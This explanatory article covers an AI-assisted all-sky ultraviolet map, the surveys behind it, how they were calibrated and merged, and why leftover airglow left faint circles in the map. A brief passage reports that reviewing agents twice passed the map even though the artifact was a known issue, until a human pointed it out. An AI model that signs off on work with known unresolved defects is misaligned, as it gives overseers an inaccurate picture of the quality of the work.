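# The Ultraviolet Sky Map That Brice Ménard Made with Claude Science

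## What the map shows and why part of the ultraviolet sky was missing

On October 8, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a map of the whole sky in ultraviolet light, the radiation just beyond the violet end of the visible spectrum. Brice Ménard, an astrophysicist at Johns Hopkins University and a researcher at Anthropic, made the map with Claude Science, the company's AI software for scientific research. *The missing map of the sky* (2026), Ménard's account of the work, presents the map as the first complete one of the ultraviolet sky. But Ménard notes in the caption that Claude Science predicted about a third of it, including much of the Galactic plane, the crowded and dusty band of sky along the Milky Way's disc.

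The map's stated purpose is teaching. Ménard often opens an astrophysics course by showing students the same sky at several wavelengths. According to *Anthropic联合天文学家，完成了第一张完整的全天紫外地图*, a Chinese-language report by 赛博禅心 (2026), he had to apologise each time he came to the ultraviolet because the available maps had holes. Anthropic also introduces the new map as an educational tool that lets students see the structure of the Milky Way at this wavelength. Teaching sets a fairly forgiving standard, since a lecture slide has to look right and show which parts are estimates. An astronomer who wants to measure something needs to know how wrong each point might be. For these users, Ménard's map includes extra layers that mark each pixel as "measured" or "predicted" and estimate its uncertainty.

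Each pixel in the map is a small cell of sky with a brightness value, either measured by an ultraviolet telescope or predicted by a model. The map combines two bands of wavelength, the far ultraviolet (FUV), centred near 154 nanometres, and the near ultraviolet (NUV), centred near 232 nanometres. The eye sees from roughly 400 to 700 nanometres. The data were gathered and processed by agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as code and web search. Anthropic describes Claude Science as a set of specialist agents that take requests in plain language.

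### What ultraviolet light adds

When lecturing, Ménard compares the sky at different wavelengths, roughly as follows. Visible light mostly shows stars. In the infrared, tiny grains of dust glow along the Milky Way. Radio waves reveal hydrogen gas, from which new stars form, and X-rays reveal violent events such as exploding stars and matter spiralling into black holes. Ultraviolet light shows the hottest stars, most of them young, and the dust they illuminate.

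Hot stars stand out in the ultraviolet because a hotter body gives off more of its light at short wavelengths. *The Ultraviolet Sky* (Bianchi, Conti and Shiao, 2013) compares stars with surface temperatures of 20,000 and 50,000 kelvin. The ratio of far-ultraviolet to green light differs between them by about 1.5 magnitudes, a factor of four. The ratio of green to red light differs by at most 0.15 magnitudes, about the size of the measurement error, so the two stars look nearly alike in visible colours.

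The hottest massive stars also burn out quickly, so a region that is bright in the ultraviolet has usually made stars recently. "Recently" means within about the last 100 million years, according to *The Galaxy Evolution Explorer*, an early overview by Martin, Fanson and colleagues of the NASA mission that supplied most of the new map's data.

Dust dims the stars behind it, an effect astronomers call extinction, and it dims them far more in ultraviolet than in visible light. With the coefficients that Bianchi and colleagues give for typical Milky Way dust, a cloud that lets through 40 per cent of a star's visible light lets through only about 9 per cent of its ultraviolet light. Dust also scatters starlight, and this produces most of the diffuse glow, the ultraviolet light that is spread across the sky rather than coming from single stars.

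The glow makes up much of the ultraviolet sky. Murthy (2014), in *GALEX Diffuse Observations of the Sky*, found that in most places stars supply less than 10 per cent of the far-ultraviolet light that reaches the telescope and less than 30 per cent of the near-ultraviolet. Some of the rest comes from the Earth's upper atmosphere and from dust within the Solar System, and must be subtracted to map the Galaxy. Surveys have repeatedly found that the glow follows the dust seen in the infrared, though with considerable scatter. Dust gives off infrared light because it is warm, but it appears in an ultraviolet map because it scatters starlight. A cloud near a hot star can therefore look much brighter in the ultraviolet than an equally thick cloud that little starlight reaches.

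In the finished map, 赛博禅心 describes shining clouds of dust around bright young stars and huge dust rings that outline the bubbles massive stars blew when they exploded. Far from the Galactic plane, faint filaments of dust reflect the combined starlight of the whole Milky Way. The Large and Small Magellanic Clouds, two neighbouring galaxies full of young stars, are below the plane.

These features rest on different kinds of evidence. The filaments lie at high Galactic latitudes, meaning at large angles from the Galactic plane, where telescopes have observed often. Many of the young stars and their clouds lie close to the plane, where much of the map is prediction. The Magellanic Clouds fall in between because of how the main survey telescope worked.

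### A telescope that had to avoid bright light

Astronomers have to map the ultraviolet sky from space because ozone in the atmosphere absorbs most of the light, and ordinary oxygen absorbs it at the far-ultraviolet end. Several spacecraft have surveyed parts of it. The largest share of the data in Ménard's map comes from GALEX, the Galaxy Evolution Explorer, which NASA launched on April 28, 2003 and decommissioned on June 28, 2013.

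GALEX was a small telescope with a mirror 50 centimetres across. A beam splitter sent incoming light to two detectors at once, one for each band. Each image covered a circle about 1.2 degrees wide, a bit more than twice the width of the full Moon. 赛博禅心 reports that GALEX made about 38,000 observations, covering roughly two-thirds of the sky. Each circle has an area of about 1.1 square degrees, so 38,000 of them would be just enough to cover the entire sky if none overlapped. Part of the sky was missing because GALEX observed some regions many times and others not at all.

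(Other counts of the same archive differ. Bianchi and colleagues list 43,717 fields with at least the near-ultraviolet detector on and 33,858 with both on, while Murthy counts 44,843 public observations. The figure of 38,000 lies between these and probably reflects a selection of usable images.)

GALEX avoided bright parts of the sky because bright light could damage its detectors, which registered photons one at a time. *The Calibration and Data Products of the Galaxy Evolution Explorer* (2007) describes how a photon strikes a light-sensitive surface and sets off an avalanche of electrons inside a pore 10 to 12 thousandths of a millimetre wide, with about ten million electrons coming out at the back. This amplification works very well for faint sources, but a bright star sets off many avalanches at the same spot. *A Correction for GALEX Spectroscopic UV Flux Distributions* (2019) explains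 that releasing charge too quickly from one spot damages the detector.

For most of the mission, operators therefore kept GALEX away from any star that would produce more than 5,000 counts per second in the far ultraviolet or 30,000 in the near ultraviolet. These limits were for safety, and the readings became inaccurate at much lower rates. Bianchi and colleagues note that the detectors already undercounted by 10 per cent at 109 counts per second in the far ultraviolet and 311 in the near ultraviolet. So GALEX's brightness values are too low for some stars even inside the area it covered, and beyond a certain point nobody can recover the true value from the data.

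In most of the sky, planners could avoid stars above the brightness limit by shifting the telescope's field of view slightly. But near the Galactic plane, bright stars are so numerous that many regions had no gap between them as large as the field. The whole circular field had to be free of stars above the limit, so a single one could rule out observing an area of more than a square degree.

The amount of sky lost depended heavily on where the operators set the limit. Martin and colleagues reported that the cautious early limit of 5,000 counts per second for both detectors ruled out half the sky. They planned to raise it tenfold, which would have opened 87 per cent of the sky to the two detectors together, but the far-ultraviolet limit stayed at 5,000 for most of the mission. *Revised Catalog of GALEX Ultraviolet Sources* (Bianchi, Shiao and Thilker, 2017), compiled from the mission's widest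 survey, covers 24,790 square degrees in both bands, or about 60 per cent of the sky.

Single bright stars and the total light falling on the detector were both concerns, but the sources disagree about whether the second was justified. *UV Properties of Galactic Globular Clusters with GALEX* (2012) attributes the avoidance of low latitudes to their high ultraviolet background, and *Modelling Dust Scattering in our Galaxy* (2016) also cites the danger from bright diffuse light. But *The Diffuse Ultraviolet Background Close to the Galactic Plane* (2020) calls the belief that this light was intense a mistake.

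The belief had rested on a cosecant law, which treats the dust as a flat, even layer with the Sun in the middle. A line of sight at an angle *b* above the layer then passes through an amount of dust proportional to 1/sin *b*, and the glow should brighten by the same factor. At 30 degrees it would be twice as bright as straight up, at 5 degrees more than eleven times as bright, and in the plane itself infinitely bright. Real dust presumably departs from this law because it blocks light as well as scattering it, so only the nearer part of the layer is visible near the plane. If the 2020 study is right, part of the ultraviolet sky was missing because the plane's brightness had been overestimated. This does not explain all of the missing area, since individual bright stars were also a real problem.

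### Two gaps, neither of them random

Near the end of the mission, the operators relaxed the limits and pointed GALEX towards the Galactic plane and the Magellanic Clouds. These late surveys recorded only the near ultraviolet because the far-ultraviolet detector had stopped working in May 2009, after repeated trouble with its power supply. Private institutions paid for some of the last observations, and those data were still missing from the public archive when Bianchi and colleagues wrote in 2017.

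The missing area is therefore larger in the far ultraviolet than in the near ultraviolet. For its comparison of GALEX with ultraviolet readings from the Voyager space probes, the 2020 study of the plane found near-ultraviolet GALEX data for 125 of the Voyager targets but far-ultraviolet data for only 19. Similarly, GALEX observed the outskirts of the Magellanic Clouds in both bands, but their inner parts mostly in the near ultraviolet alone. 赛博禅心 says that GALEX avoided the entire Galactic plane, which is close to true of the far ultraviolet and of the main mission, but was no longer true of the near ultraviolet by the time GALEX stopped observing. Ménard's wording, that the predicted area includes "much of" the plane, is more accurate.

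Murthy's tables of the diffuse glow give a rough measure of how unevenly GALEX covered the sky. They contain about 232 million lines, one for each small patch of sky in each exposure. The strip within 10 degrees of the plane makes up about 17 per cent of the sky but only 5.5 per cent of the lines, less than a third of its proportional share. Some of that imbalance comes from repeat observations elsewhere, so the line count reflects how often GALEX observed each area as well as how much area it covered.

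The large gaps in the map lie where hot stars are most common and dust is thickest, so the missing third is far from a random sample of the sky. Bianchi and colleagues estimate that the density of hot stars varies with latitude by more than a factor of seven, before any allowance for dust. *The Diffuse Ultraviolet Foreground* (2013) describes the selection effects in GALEX's observations as severe. If GALEX had skipped fields at random, each gap would contain ordinary sky similar to its surroundings and would be comparatively easy to fill in. Some small gaps around isolated bright stars far from the plane are a little like that, although even there the missing field is the one with the bright star in it.

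A model that predicts the missing ultraviolet values can learn how dust, starlight and ultraviolet glow are related only where a telescope has measured all three, which is mostly in the emptier parts of the sky. It must then apply that relation to the most crowded parts. Nobody can directly check the reported accuracy of about 10 per cent where the ultraviolet measurements are missing.

The UltraViolet EXplorer (UVEX) may make some of those measurements in the next decade. NASA has committed to launching it in 2031, and Gough (2026), in *NASA's New UV Space Telescope Will Launch in 2031*, describes it as about 100 times more powerful than GALEX. Caltech (2026), which leads the mission, says UVEX will make the first deep ultraviolet maps of the whole sky. Where UVEX observes regions that GALEX had to skip, astronomers will be able to compare Ménard's predictions with real measurements.

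## The surveys and how they were put on one scale

In the summer of 2026, Ménard asked Claude Science, in 赛博禅心's summary, to find all the available ultraviolet data, put them on the same scale, combine them into one map, and fill in every patch that no ultraviolet telescope has observed. Astronomers already knew how to combine surveys, but calibrating them against each other pixel by pixel is tedious, and researchers kept putting it off for more urgent work.

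The ultraviolet data came from GALEX, NASA's Swift satellite and a South Korean instrument called FIMS/SPEAR. In the table, an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree and an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute.

| Survey | Wavelengths (nanometres) | Finest detail | Sky covered | Band it can add to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GALEX | 134–179 and 177–283 | 4 to 5 arcseconds | about two-thirds | FUV and NUV |
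| Swift | three filters centred near 193, 225 and 260 | about 2.5 arcseconds | many small, scattered fields | NUV |
| FIMS/SPEAR | 135–175 | 5 arcminutes | about 80 per cent | FUV |

Only GALEX observed in both bands, so it is the natural reference for the other surveys. The new map's bands are centred within about a nanometre of GALEX's, which Bianchi and colleagues give as 153 and 231 nanometres in their 2017 catalogue.

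NASA launched Swift in 2004 to study gamma-ray bursts, and its ultraviolet telescope points at individual targets instead of surveying the sky. Each image is about 17 arcminutes across, so about 14 of them cover the area of one GALEX field. Swift did observe the Galactic plane. *Massive Acquisition of Ultraviolet Color Excess Information from GALEX and UVOT Bands* (2025) used stars measured by both telescopes to map how much dust dims ultraviolet light, and the Galactic disc stands out clearly in the Swift maps.

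FIMS/SPEAR was a spectrograph, an instrument that splits light by wavelength, aboard the satellite STSAT-1, which launched in September 2003. It viewed the sky through a slit 7.4 degrees long and about 4 arcminutes wide. On each orbit it swept the slit along a half-circle of sky, recording a strip about 7 degrees wide, and over a year the strips shifted all the way round the sky. Seon, Edelstein and colleagues (2010) explain in *Observation of the Far-ultraviolet Continuum Background with SPEAR/FIMS* that a shutter could cut the incoming light to 10 per cent or 1 per cent so the instrument could safely observe bright sources. About 15 per cent of the survey observations used the 10 per cent setting.

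FIMS/SPEAR recorded much less detail than GALEX. The main maps by Seon and colleagues have pixels about a degree wide, each nearly as large as an entire GALEX image. The Mikulski Archive for Space Telescopes (MAST), which hosts the data from both missions, also offers a FIMS/SPEAR map with pixels about 7 arcminutes wide. According to MAST's tutorial *Working with FIMS-SPEAR Hyperspectral HEALPix Maps*, the finer map is noisier and has small bright and dark dots all over it.

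### Earlier maps of the glow

Astronomers have been mapping the diffuse glow for more than fifty years. In March 1970 a Geiger counter on a rocket mapped about half the sky, with a resolution of only 10 degrees. French researchers later made a coarse map from the D2B-Aura satellite. An experiment called NUVIEWS mapped a quarter of the sky in a narrow band near 174 nanometres, with a resolution of 5 to 10 arcminutes.

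GALEX made much better maps possible. *Mapping the Diffuse Ultraviolet Sky with the Galaxy Evolution Explorer* (Murthy and colleagues, 2010) covers almost 75 per cent of the sky in both bands. *The diffuse galactic far-ultraviolet sky* (Hamden and colleagues, 2013) covers 65 per cent in the far ultraviolet only, in pixels of about 12 square arcminutes. The two maps probably differ in coverage because they use different observations and pixel sizes. In 2014 Murthy released maps of the observed sky in both bands at 6 arcminutes, along with the finer tables described earlier.

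Researchers were still using Murthy's data shortly before Ménard's map appeared. *Far-Ultraviolet diffuse emission as a tracer of Galactic extinction* (2026), a study of the sky around the north Galactic pole, takes its ultraviolet brightness values from that data. Areas that GALEX did not cover appear dark in the study, so some gaps remained even in the part of the sky that GALEX could observe most easily.

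The maps also differ on whether the glow follows the cosecant law, which says that it brightens towards the plane as 1/sin *b*. Murthy and colleagues found that the law described their data, with a slope of 545 photon units in the far ultraviolet and 433 in the near ultraviolet. (A photon unit is one photon per square centimetre per second per steradian per ångström.) Hamden and colleagues found that the law did not fit. Seon and colleagues had data from the plane itself and found that the law clearly fails within about 3 degrees of it, where the glow is fainter than predicted. They attribute this to heavy extinction in the disc.

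### Is it the first complete map?

Anthropic calls Ménard's result "the first complete map of the sky in UV light". Taken literally, this leaves out TD-1, a European satellite that surveyed the whole sky for ultraviolet stars between 1972 and 1974. In *Ultraviolet Sky Surveys*, a review written before GALEX flew, Brosch treats TD-1 as the benchmark for all later surveys. The published TD-1 catalogue lists 31,215 stars, each measured in four bands between 135 and 290 nanometres. Brosch added up the starlight in boxes 4 degrees wide and called the result a fuzzy view of the entire sky. Another group had already turned the TD-1 results into an *Atlas of the Ultraviolet Sky* in 1988.

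TD-1 recorded only bright stars, though. Brosch compares its view of the ultraviolet sky with what astronomers knew of the visible sky about a century earlier, when they had just begun to photograph it. The limits given by Brosch and by Bianchi and colleagues imply that GALEX's quickest survey could detect stars roughly 2,000 times fainter than TD-1 could. But TD-1 could measure the bright stars that kept GALEX out of the plane. A star at GALEX's far-ultraviolet safety limit was about six times brighter than the faintest star TD-1 could measure reliably. 赛博禅心 does not list TD-1 among the new map's inputs.

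The claim also depends on what counts as ultraviolet light. NASA published an all-sky map, with some gaps, from the Extreme Ultraviolet Explorer, which launched in 1992 and observed at much shorter wavelengths. *New Horizons' new map of the galaxy* (2025) reports that the New Horizons spacecraft scanned about 83 per cent of the sky in Lyman-alpha, a single wavelength that hydrogen emits and scatters.

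Unlike these maps, Ménard's combines faint stars with the diffuse glow, in the two GALEX bands, over the whole sky, so "first complete" seems fair in that sense. Every pixel has a value, but the map's observational coverage is about as incomplete as the GALEX archive's.

### What "unobserved" means

Ultraviolet telescopes had already observed much of the missing third. 赛博禅心 is wrong to say that none ever had, a claim that goes further than Anthropic's.

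FIMS/SPEAR missed only about a fifth of the sky, while GALEX missed a third, so FIMS/SPEAR must have observed at least two-fifths of the area that GALEX missed. Seon and colleagues found that Vela was the brightest region in the FIMS/SPEAR maps, both in total light and in the diffuse glow alone. Vela contains the remains of an exploded star and lies less than 3 degrees from the centre line of the plane.

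The figure of 80 per cent slightly overstates the coverage. Seon and colleagues note that a one-degree pixel can count as observed even when some of the smaller pixels inside it received no exposure, especially at the edges of a scan. A finer grid would show less coverage. But Vela is several degrees across, so FIMS/SPEAR certainly observed it.

In the near ultraviolet, GALEX's own late surveys covered much of the Galactic plane. The Keck Institute for Space Studies, which helped pay for this work, says the team raised the detector's count-rate limit tenfold and in some cases removed it. The resulting image covers a strip 20 degrees wide along the full 360 degrees of the plane, an area of 7,200 square degrees, or about 17 per cent of the sky. It shows star clusters, wisps of gas from exploded stars and dark lanes of dust.

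Some of these late observations are hard to use. MAST explains that in its last phase GALEX often swept across many degrees of sky instead of staring at one field. The mission had little money and few staff by then, and nobody adapted the calibration software to the new way of observing. MAST now offers the scans to the public, but not through its ordinary GALEX search tools, so an agent using only those tools would not find them. With enough care, astronomers can get good results from this period. *Deep GALEX UV Survey of the Kepler Field. I. Point Source Catalog* lists 669,928 near-ultraviolet sources from 2012 observations of only 104 square degrees.

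"Unobserved" therefore means different things in the two bands. In the far ultraviolet, much of the unobserved area has coarse FIMS/SPEAR readings and TD-1 measurements of its brightest stars, but no images as sharp as GALEX's. In the near ultraviolet, sharp images exist for much of the plane, though many are poorly calibrated. 赛博禅心 does not mention these late images, which suggests that the agents made little use of them.

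GALEX covers about two-thirds of the map and predictions cover about one-third, which also suggests that Swift and FIMS/SPEAR filled very little of it. Perhaps the agents judged the FIMS/SPEAR pixels too coarse to count as measurements and used them mainly for calibration. If so, those readings could still be used to roughly check the far-ultraviolet predictions, averaged over a degree or so.

### Preparing each survey

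According to 赛博禅心, the agents searched the web for public surveys and downloaded them. They made each survey internally consistent and dealt with the glare around bright stars. Then they cross-calibrated the instruments, redrew the data at one resolution and in one coordinate system, and merged them. A diagram separates the steps that followed fixed rules from those that the agents learned from the data with statistical methods. The account does not give the settings or formulas for each step, but astronomers who worked with the same archives have described the problems that the agents would have met.

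Making the GALEX images consistent with each other takes a lot of work because they were taken over a decade with very different exposure times. The widest survey spent about 100 seconds on each field, the medium-depth survey about 1,500 seconds, and the deepest tens of thousands of seconds. The near-ultraviolet detector's response also changed in 2010 and 2011, so the GALEX team had to recalibrate the later images.

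Bianchi and colleagues also found errors in the archive, where GALEX's own software had sometimes combined images of different places as if they showed the same field. In the worst case, the centres were almost 27 arcminutes apart. They repaired 640 fields and discarded the outer rim of every image, where distortions and stray signals produced many false sources.

Two teams processed the FIMS/SPEAR observations separately. When MAST divided one team's map by the other's, the ratio was about 1 over most of the sky but ranged from nearly 0 to more than 2 in scattered patches. Some of this variation arises because the teams removed stars differently. Anyone who merges the data has to choose one version, and the choice could change the brightness of some patches by a factor of two.

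The glare is difficult to remove because real dust can look like it. Light from a bright star scatters inside the telescope and creates a false halo around the star. Seon and colleagues point out that luminous ultraviolet stars also light up dust over large areas around them. A small mask therefore leaves some of the false halo in the map, while a large one removes real glow. For FIMS/SPEAR, the software discarded every photon within 3 arcminutes of any spot well above the local background. 赛博禅心 does not say how large an area the agents treated around each star.

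### Cross-calibration

Cross-calibration means adjusting the readings of different instruments so that they give the same value for the same patch of sky. The simplest method is to compare patches that two instruments both observed.

Suppose that GALEX reads 500 photon units in one patch and 1,500 in another, while a second instrument reads 700 and 1,900. (These numbers are invented.) GALEX's reading rises by 1,000 between the patches and the other instrument's by 1,200, so the slope is 1,200 / 1,000 = 1.2. If the slope were the only difference, the second instrument would read 1.2 × 500 = 600 in the fainter patch. It reads 700, so there is also an offset of 100:

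second instrument = 1.2 × GALEX + 100

Subtracting the offset from a new reading and dividing the result by the slope puts the reading on the GALEX scale. A reading of 1,300 becomes (1,300 − 100) / 1.2 = 1,000. This works even where GALEX never observed, if the same slope and offset apply there.

The slope usually reflects how sensitive each instrument is. The offset comes from light or electronic noise that only one of the instruments adds, and it matters most where the sky is dark. Without the offset, the reading of 1,300 in this example would become 1,083, which is 8 per cent too high, and a faint patch with a reading of 220 would become 183 instead of 100.

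Seon and colleagues faced this problem within a single instrument. They compared patches of sky that FIMS/SPEAR had observed both with the shutter fully open and at the 10 per cent setting. At the lower setting, the light from the sky should fall to a tenth, but the detector's own background should stay the same. A straight line fitted to many patches gave a scale factor of 0.10, as the designers had intended, and a detector background of about 190 photon units. That background is substantial compared with the median brightness of their map, 1,250 photon units.

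They also checked the result by eye. If they changed the background by more than about 50 units, the areas observed at the 10 per cent setting looked unrealistically bright or faint in the combined map. Readings at that setting have to be multiplied by ten, so an error of 50 units becomes one of 500.

Because GALEX is the reference, any error in its scale carries over to the whole map. GALEX's calibration relies on standard stars used for the Hubble Space Telescope, but Bianchi and colleagues note that all but one of the white dwarfs among them are so bright that GALEX undercounts their light. *Ultraviolet Extinction at High Galactic Latitudes* (2013) identifies a shift in the zero point of either band as the main concern with the GALEX data, but says the effect on its own results should be small. Cross-calibration cannot remove such an error, because it only makes the other instruments agree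 with GALEX.

### Why different filters make this harder

A single slope works only if both instruments have the same relative sensitivity to each wavelength, or if the light has the same mix of wavelengths everywhere. Suppose the slope of 1.2 came from patches lit by hot stars, and the second instrument is more sensitive to longer wavelengths than GALEX. Cooler stars give off more of their light at those wavelengths, so the right slope for a patch lit by them might be 1.5. A reading of 1,300 in that patch would then mean 800 on the GALEX scale instead of 1,000.

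Colours vary across the real sky. Seon and colleagues compared light at the shorter and longer wavelengths of the FIMS/SPEAR band and found that the sky divides roughly into two parts by their ratio, mostly because hot stars are unevenly spread along the plane. Starlight scattered by dust also has a slightly different colour from light coming directly from the stars. These differences should be modest in the far ultraviolet, where FIMS/SPEAR and GALEX cover similar wavelengths.

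They are a bigger problem for Swift, whose three filters divide a range that GALEX records as one wide band. Interstellar dust absorbs especially strongly near 217.5 nanometres, close to the centre of Swift's middle filter. This absorption affects GALEX's total less because its band is so wide. The correct slope between the two therefore depends on how much dust lies in front of the stars, and the plane, where the map most needs extra data, has the most dust. Swift's other two filters also let through a little visible light, which makes cool stars seem brighter in the ultraviolet than they are. An astronomer can reduce these errors by combining the three filters to imitate GALEX's band, or by using a different conversion for each type of star.

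The offset can vary too. Zodiacal light, sunlight scattered by dust in the Solar System, contributes to the near ultraviolet but is negligible in the far ultraviolet. Airglow from Earth's upper atmosphere changes from one observation to the next. Seon and colleagues left out a strong oxygen line at 135.6 nanometres for this reason, but GALEX's far-ultraviolet band includes that wavelength and cannot separate it from the rest. A single offset for the entire GALEX survey would leave some airglow behind, and leftover airglow caused the faint circles that Ménard later noticed in the map.

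### Matching the grids and merging

Once their brightness scales agree, the surveys must also be put on the same grid. One FIMS/SPEAR resolution element is 5 arcminutes across and covers about 5,000 GALEX elements. Blurring GALEX to match would remove most of its detail. Redrawing FIMS/SPEAR on a finer grid keeps the GALEX detail but adds none to the FIMS/SPEAR data, which appear as smooth patches.

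Changing a map's coordinates also makes it less sharp, because each new pixel takes its value from several old ones. One of the two FIMS/SPEAR teams published its maps in Galactic coordinates, which run along the Milky Way, and the other used ecliptic coordinates, which follow the Earth's orbit. When MAST rotated a map from one system to the other, it became visibly blurrier. The tutorial recommends rotating the most detailed version available and then reducing its resolution.

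The agents then merged everything by priority, with GALEX measurements first and model predictions last, so a prediction could never replace a measurement. 赛博禅心 does not give the order in between, where Swift and FIMS/SPEAR presumably belong. A weighted average would have made smoother joins and given precise readings more weight than noisy ones, but many pixels would then have been part measurement and part prediction.

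A strict order is simpler, but it has two weaknesses. GALEX takes priority even where its reading is poor, such as on a star so bright that GALEX undercounts its light, unless earlier processing has removed that reading. And where the map switches from one source to another, any remaining calibration error appears as a jump in brightness. In the invented example, forgetting the offset would leave a jump of 83 photon units along the edge of the GALEX data, even though the true brightness was 1,000 on both sides.

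## The faint circles that two rounds of AI review missed

Calibration errors left visible edges between GALEX images in the map. One evening, while looking through the processed images, Ménard noticed faint circles in the darkest part of the sky, each slightly brighter or darker than its surroundings. 赛博禅心 explains that the circles were the footprints of individual GALEX observations. Every GALEX image contains some airglow, and the agents had not subtracted all of it.

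Claude had listed this as a known problem at the start of the project. Other agents reviewed the map in two rounds and passed it both times. Ménard then told Claude that he could see discs left by single observations and asked whether it could fix them. The agents traced the discs to leftover airglow, and Claude corrected all 38,000 observations again. This took a few hours, and the discs disappeared.

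### Why airglow leaves circles

The airglow in GALEX's images comes from oxygen atoms high above the Earth, which emit light at a few specific wavelengths. Two are in or near the far-ultraviolet band, and a weaker one is in the near ultraviolet. *The Diffuse Ultraviolet Foreground* puts the expected level at about 200 photon units in the far ultraviolet and 100 in the near ultraviolet. *GALEX Observations of Diffuse UV Radiation at High Spatial Resolution* (2008) gives 100 to 200 units, while Murthy, Henry and Sujatha (2010), in *Mapping the Diffuse Ultraviolet Sky with GALEX*, give 200 to 300 for either band. The darkest sky is only a few hundred units bright in the far ultraviolet, so the airglow can be nearly as bright as the sky behind it.

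If airglow were constant, it would raise the whole map by the same amount and leave no circles. But it changes with the time of night. GALEX observed only between 20:00 and 04:00 local time, measured at the point on the Earth beneath the spacecraft. From millions of readings of the detectors' total count rates, *The Diffuse Ultraviolet Foreground* derives a formula for the far-ultraviolet airglow relative to its level around midnight. With the coefficients rounded, it is

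airglow = −8 − 1.9*t* + 6.2*t*²

where *t* is the number of hours after midnight and the result is in photon units. Two hours after midnight the airglow has risen by about 20 units, and after four hours by about 90. The spacecraft moved so fast that it crossed all eight hours of local time in about 20 minutes, by the study's reckoning.

Airglow also depends on the viewing direction. The study fits this part with 2000 × e^(−*a*²), where *a* is the angle from the Sun in radians. The formula gives 170 units at 90 degrees from the Sun, the closest that GALEX pointed, and 25 units at 120 degrees. Two neighbouring fields could therefore differ by more than 100 units of airglow if GALEX observed them at different times of night or year.

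The airglow is much more even within one image. *Time variations in the UV background* (2022) examined regions that GALEX had observed many times and found that the changes appeared as a rise in brightness across the whole field. An error in the subtraction therefore has the same shape as the field, a disc about 1.2 degrees wide with a sharp rim. Dust clouds don't have sharp rims or repeat at regular intervals across the sky.

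Murthy added together many images from different parts of the sky, so that real structure averaged out, and found that the edge of the detectors' field was about 5 per cent brighter than the centre in the far ultraviolet and up to 10 per cent brighter in the near ultraviolet. One suggested cause is light scattering off the shiny edge of the near-ultraviolet detector. The effect applies to all the light in the image, including airglow and zodiacal light. Near-ultraviolet images far from the Galactic plane often record about 1,000 units in total, so a 10 per cent difference is about 100 units. Subtracting a single number from such an image would leave a bright ring even if the number were right on average.

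### An example in published data

The 2010 map has a similar problem. Its published table includes three GALEX fields that lie almost in a line, with centres about 0.9 degrees apart, close enough for neighbouring fields to overlap. The table lists far-ultraviolet brightnesses in photon units.

| Galactic latitude of the centre | Total brightness | Airglow subtracted | Brightness left |
|---|---|---|---|
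| −47.6° | 455 | 124 | 331 |
| −48.5° | 446 | 219 | 227 |
| −49.5° | 514 | 119 | 395 |

The first two fields differed by only 9 units before the subtraction. Afterwards they differ by 104, and a map made from these values would show the middle field as a dark disc. An excessive subtraction seems more likely than a darker sky, because the middle field overlaps both neighbours and the team subtracted much more airglow from it than from them.

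Murthy and colleagues acknowledged the weakness, estimating the uncertainty in the airglow at about 50 units and the total uncertainty in their brightnesses, which includes real variation within each field, at about 300. They knew that airglow depended strongly on the local time of the observation, but could not easily recover that time from the archive. Murthy later reconstructed it from tracking data on the spacecraft's orbit, which he describes as "rather painful".

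### Why the circles showed only in the darkest sky

Suppose the subtraction leaves one field 20 units too bright and its neighbour 20 units too dark. If the true brightness of both is 300 units, the map shows 320 and 280, a difference of 14 per cent. If the true brightness is 5,000 units, as it can be around groups of hot stars, the map shows 5,020 and 4,980, a difference of less than 1 per cent.

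All-sky maps often use a logarithmic brightness scale to make both faint and bright regions visible. On a scale from 200 to 10,000 units with 256 shades of grey, the step would be almost 9 shades in the dark region but about half a shade, too little to see, in the bright region.

Dust also hides the circles in brighter regions. Murthy and colleagues found that the glow varies by 50 to 200 units within a single field, depending on how much structure the field contains. A 40-unit step is hard to see among filaments of that contrast, but easier to see in the emptiest fields, which contain little else.

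Random noise is much larger in a single pixel than in the average over a whole field. Murthy calculated that in a typical 100-second exposure, with a far-ultraviolet glow of 100 units, the noise is 18 units in a pixel 2 arcminutes wide but 0.5 units in the average over the field. For a total brightness of 400 units, these figures double to 36 and 1. An error of 20 units is then about half the noise in one pixel but 20 times the noise in the field's average. A test that compares pixels one at a time could therefore easily miss a disc that a person sees when looking at the whole picture.

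### What astronomers already knew

Astronomers had been dealing with airglow in GALEX data for almost two decades. The 2008 study noted that airglow was the only part of the diffuse light that changed during a visit, GALEX's term for one continuous exposure. The study treated the level at local midnight as zero and added up the excess over each visit, which averaged about 85 units.

Ordinary users of the archive can largely ignore the problem. To measure a star, an astronomer subtracts the brightness of the sky around it, and the airglow disappears with the rest of the background. The mission's standard images suit this work, but Murthy notes that anyone who wants the background itself has to process them further. *UV LIGHTS* (2025), which traces the faint outer edges of galaxies, reprocesses the GALEX data with a method designed for very faint light.

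Murthy dealt with airglow in more detail in his 2014 release. He corrected each of 100,864 visits separately because the airglow can change from one visit to the next. To test the result, he compared visits to the same patch of sky, which should agree once the foreground is gone. The typical scatter was about 20 units in the far ultraviolet and 40 in the near ultraviolet. GALEX observed most fields in only one short visit, so for those he had nothing to compare and entered an arbitrary value of 50 units for the scatter.

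He also published a table of the predicted airglow and zodiacal light for every observation, which MAST has hosted since. An agent searching for GALEX data could have found both the warning and a ready-made correction. 赛博禅心 does not say whether the agents used the table. Even if they did, a remaining scatter of 20 to 40 units would have been enough to produce faint circles in a sky of 300 units. Even a competent first attempt could therefore be expected to leave circles, and the agents needed a further step to find and remove them.

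*The diffuse galactic far-ultraviolet sky* describes an earlier map made without a separate step to subtract airglow. It reports a constant glow of about 300 units that did not follow the dust, and lists airglow among the possible causes. Subtracting a constant was good enough for studying how the glow relates to dust across large areas, but it could not make neighbouring fields match.

Ménard had worked on a closely related problem. In *Broadband Intensity Tomography* (2018), Chiang, Ménard and Schiminovich used GALEX images to study ultraviolet light from distant galaxies. Much of this light is too faint to be seen as separate sources, so they compared the background's brightness with the positions of about 1.5 million galaxies and quasars at known distances. If the background is slightly brighter near galaxies at a certain distance, some of the light must come from that distance.

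The team started from Murthy's corrected data and cleaned them further. They trimmed each field from 1.2 degrees to 1 degree across because the edges were poor, removed outlying pixels, and discarded fields with a lot of dust. Then they subtracted each field's own median brightness, which removed any leftover offset and gave every field the same zero point.

This last step would have removed the circles from Ménard's new map, but also most of the Milky Way. A dark field with a median of 300 units and a bright one with a median of 3,000 would both end up with a median of zero. Chiang and colleagues could accept that because they needed only the small variations within each field, and leftover airglow does not follow the positions of distant galaxies. To map the sky's ultraviolet glow itself, the agents had to separate the airglow in each field from the real light.

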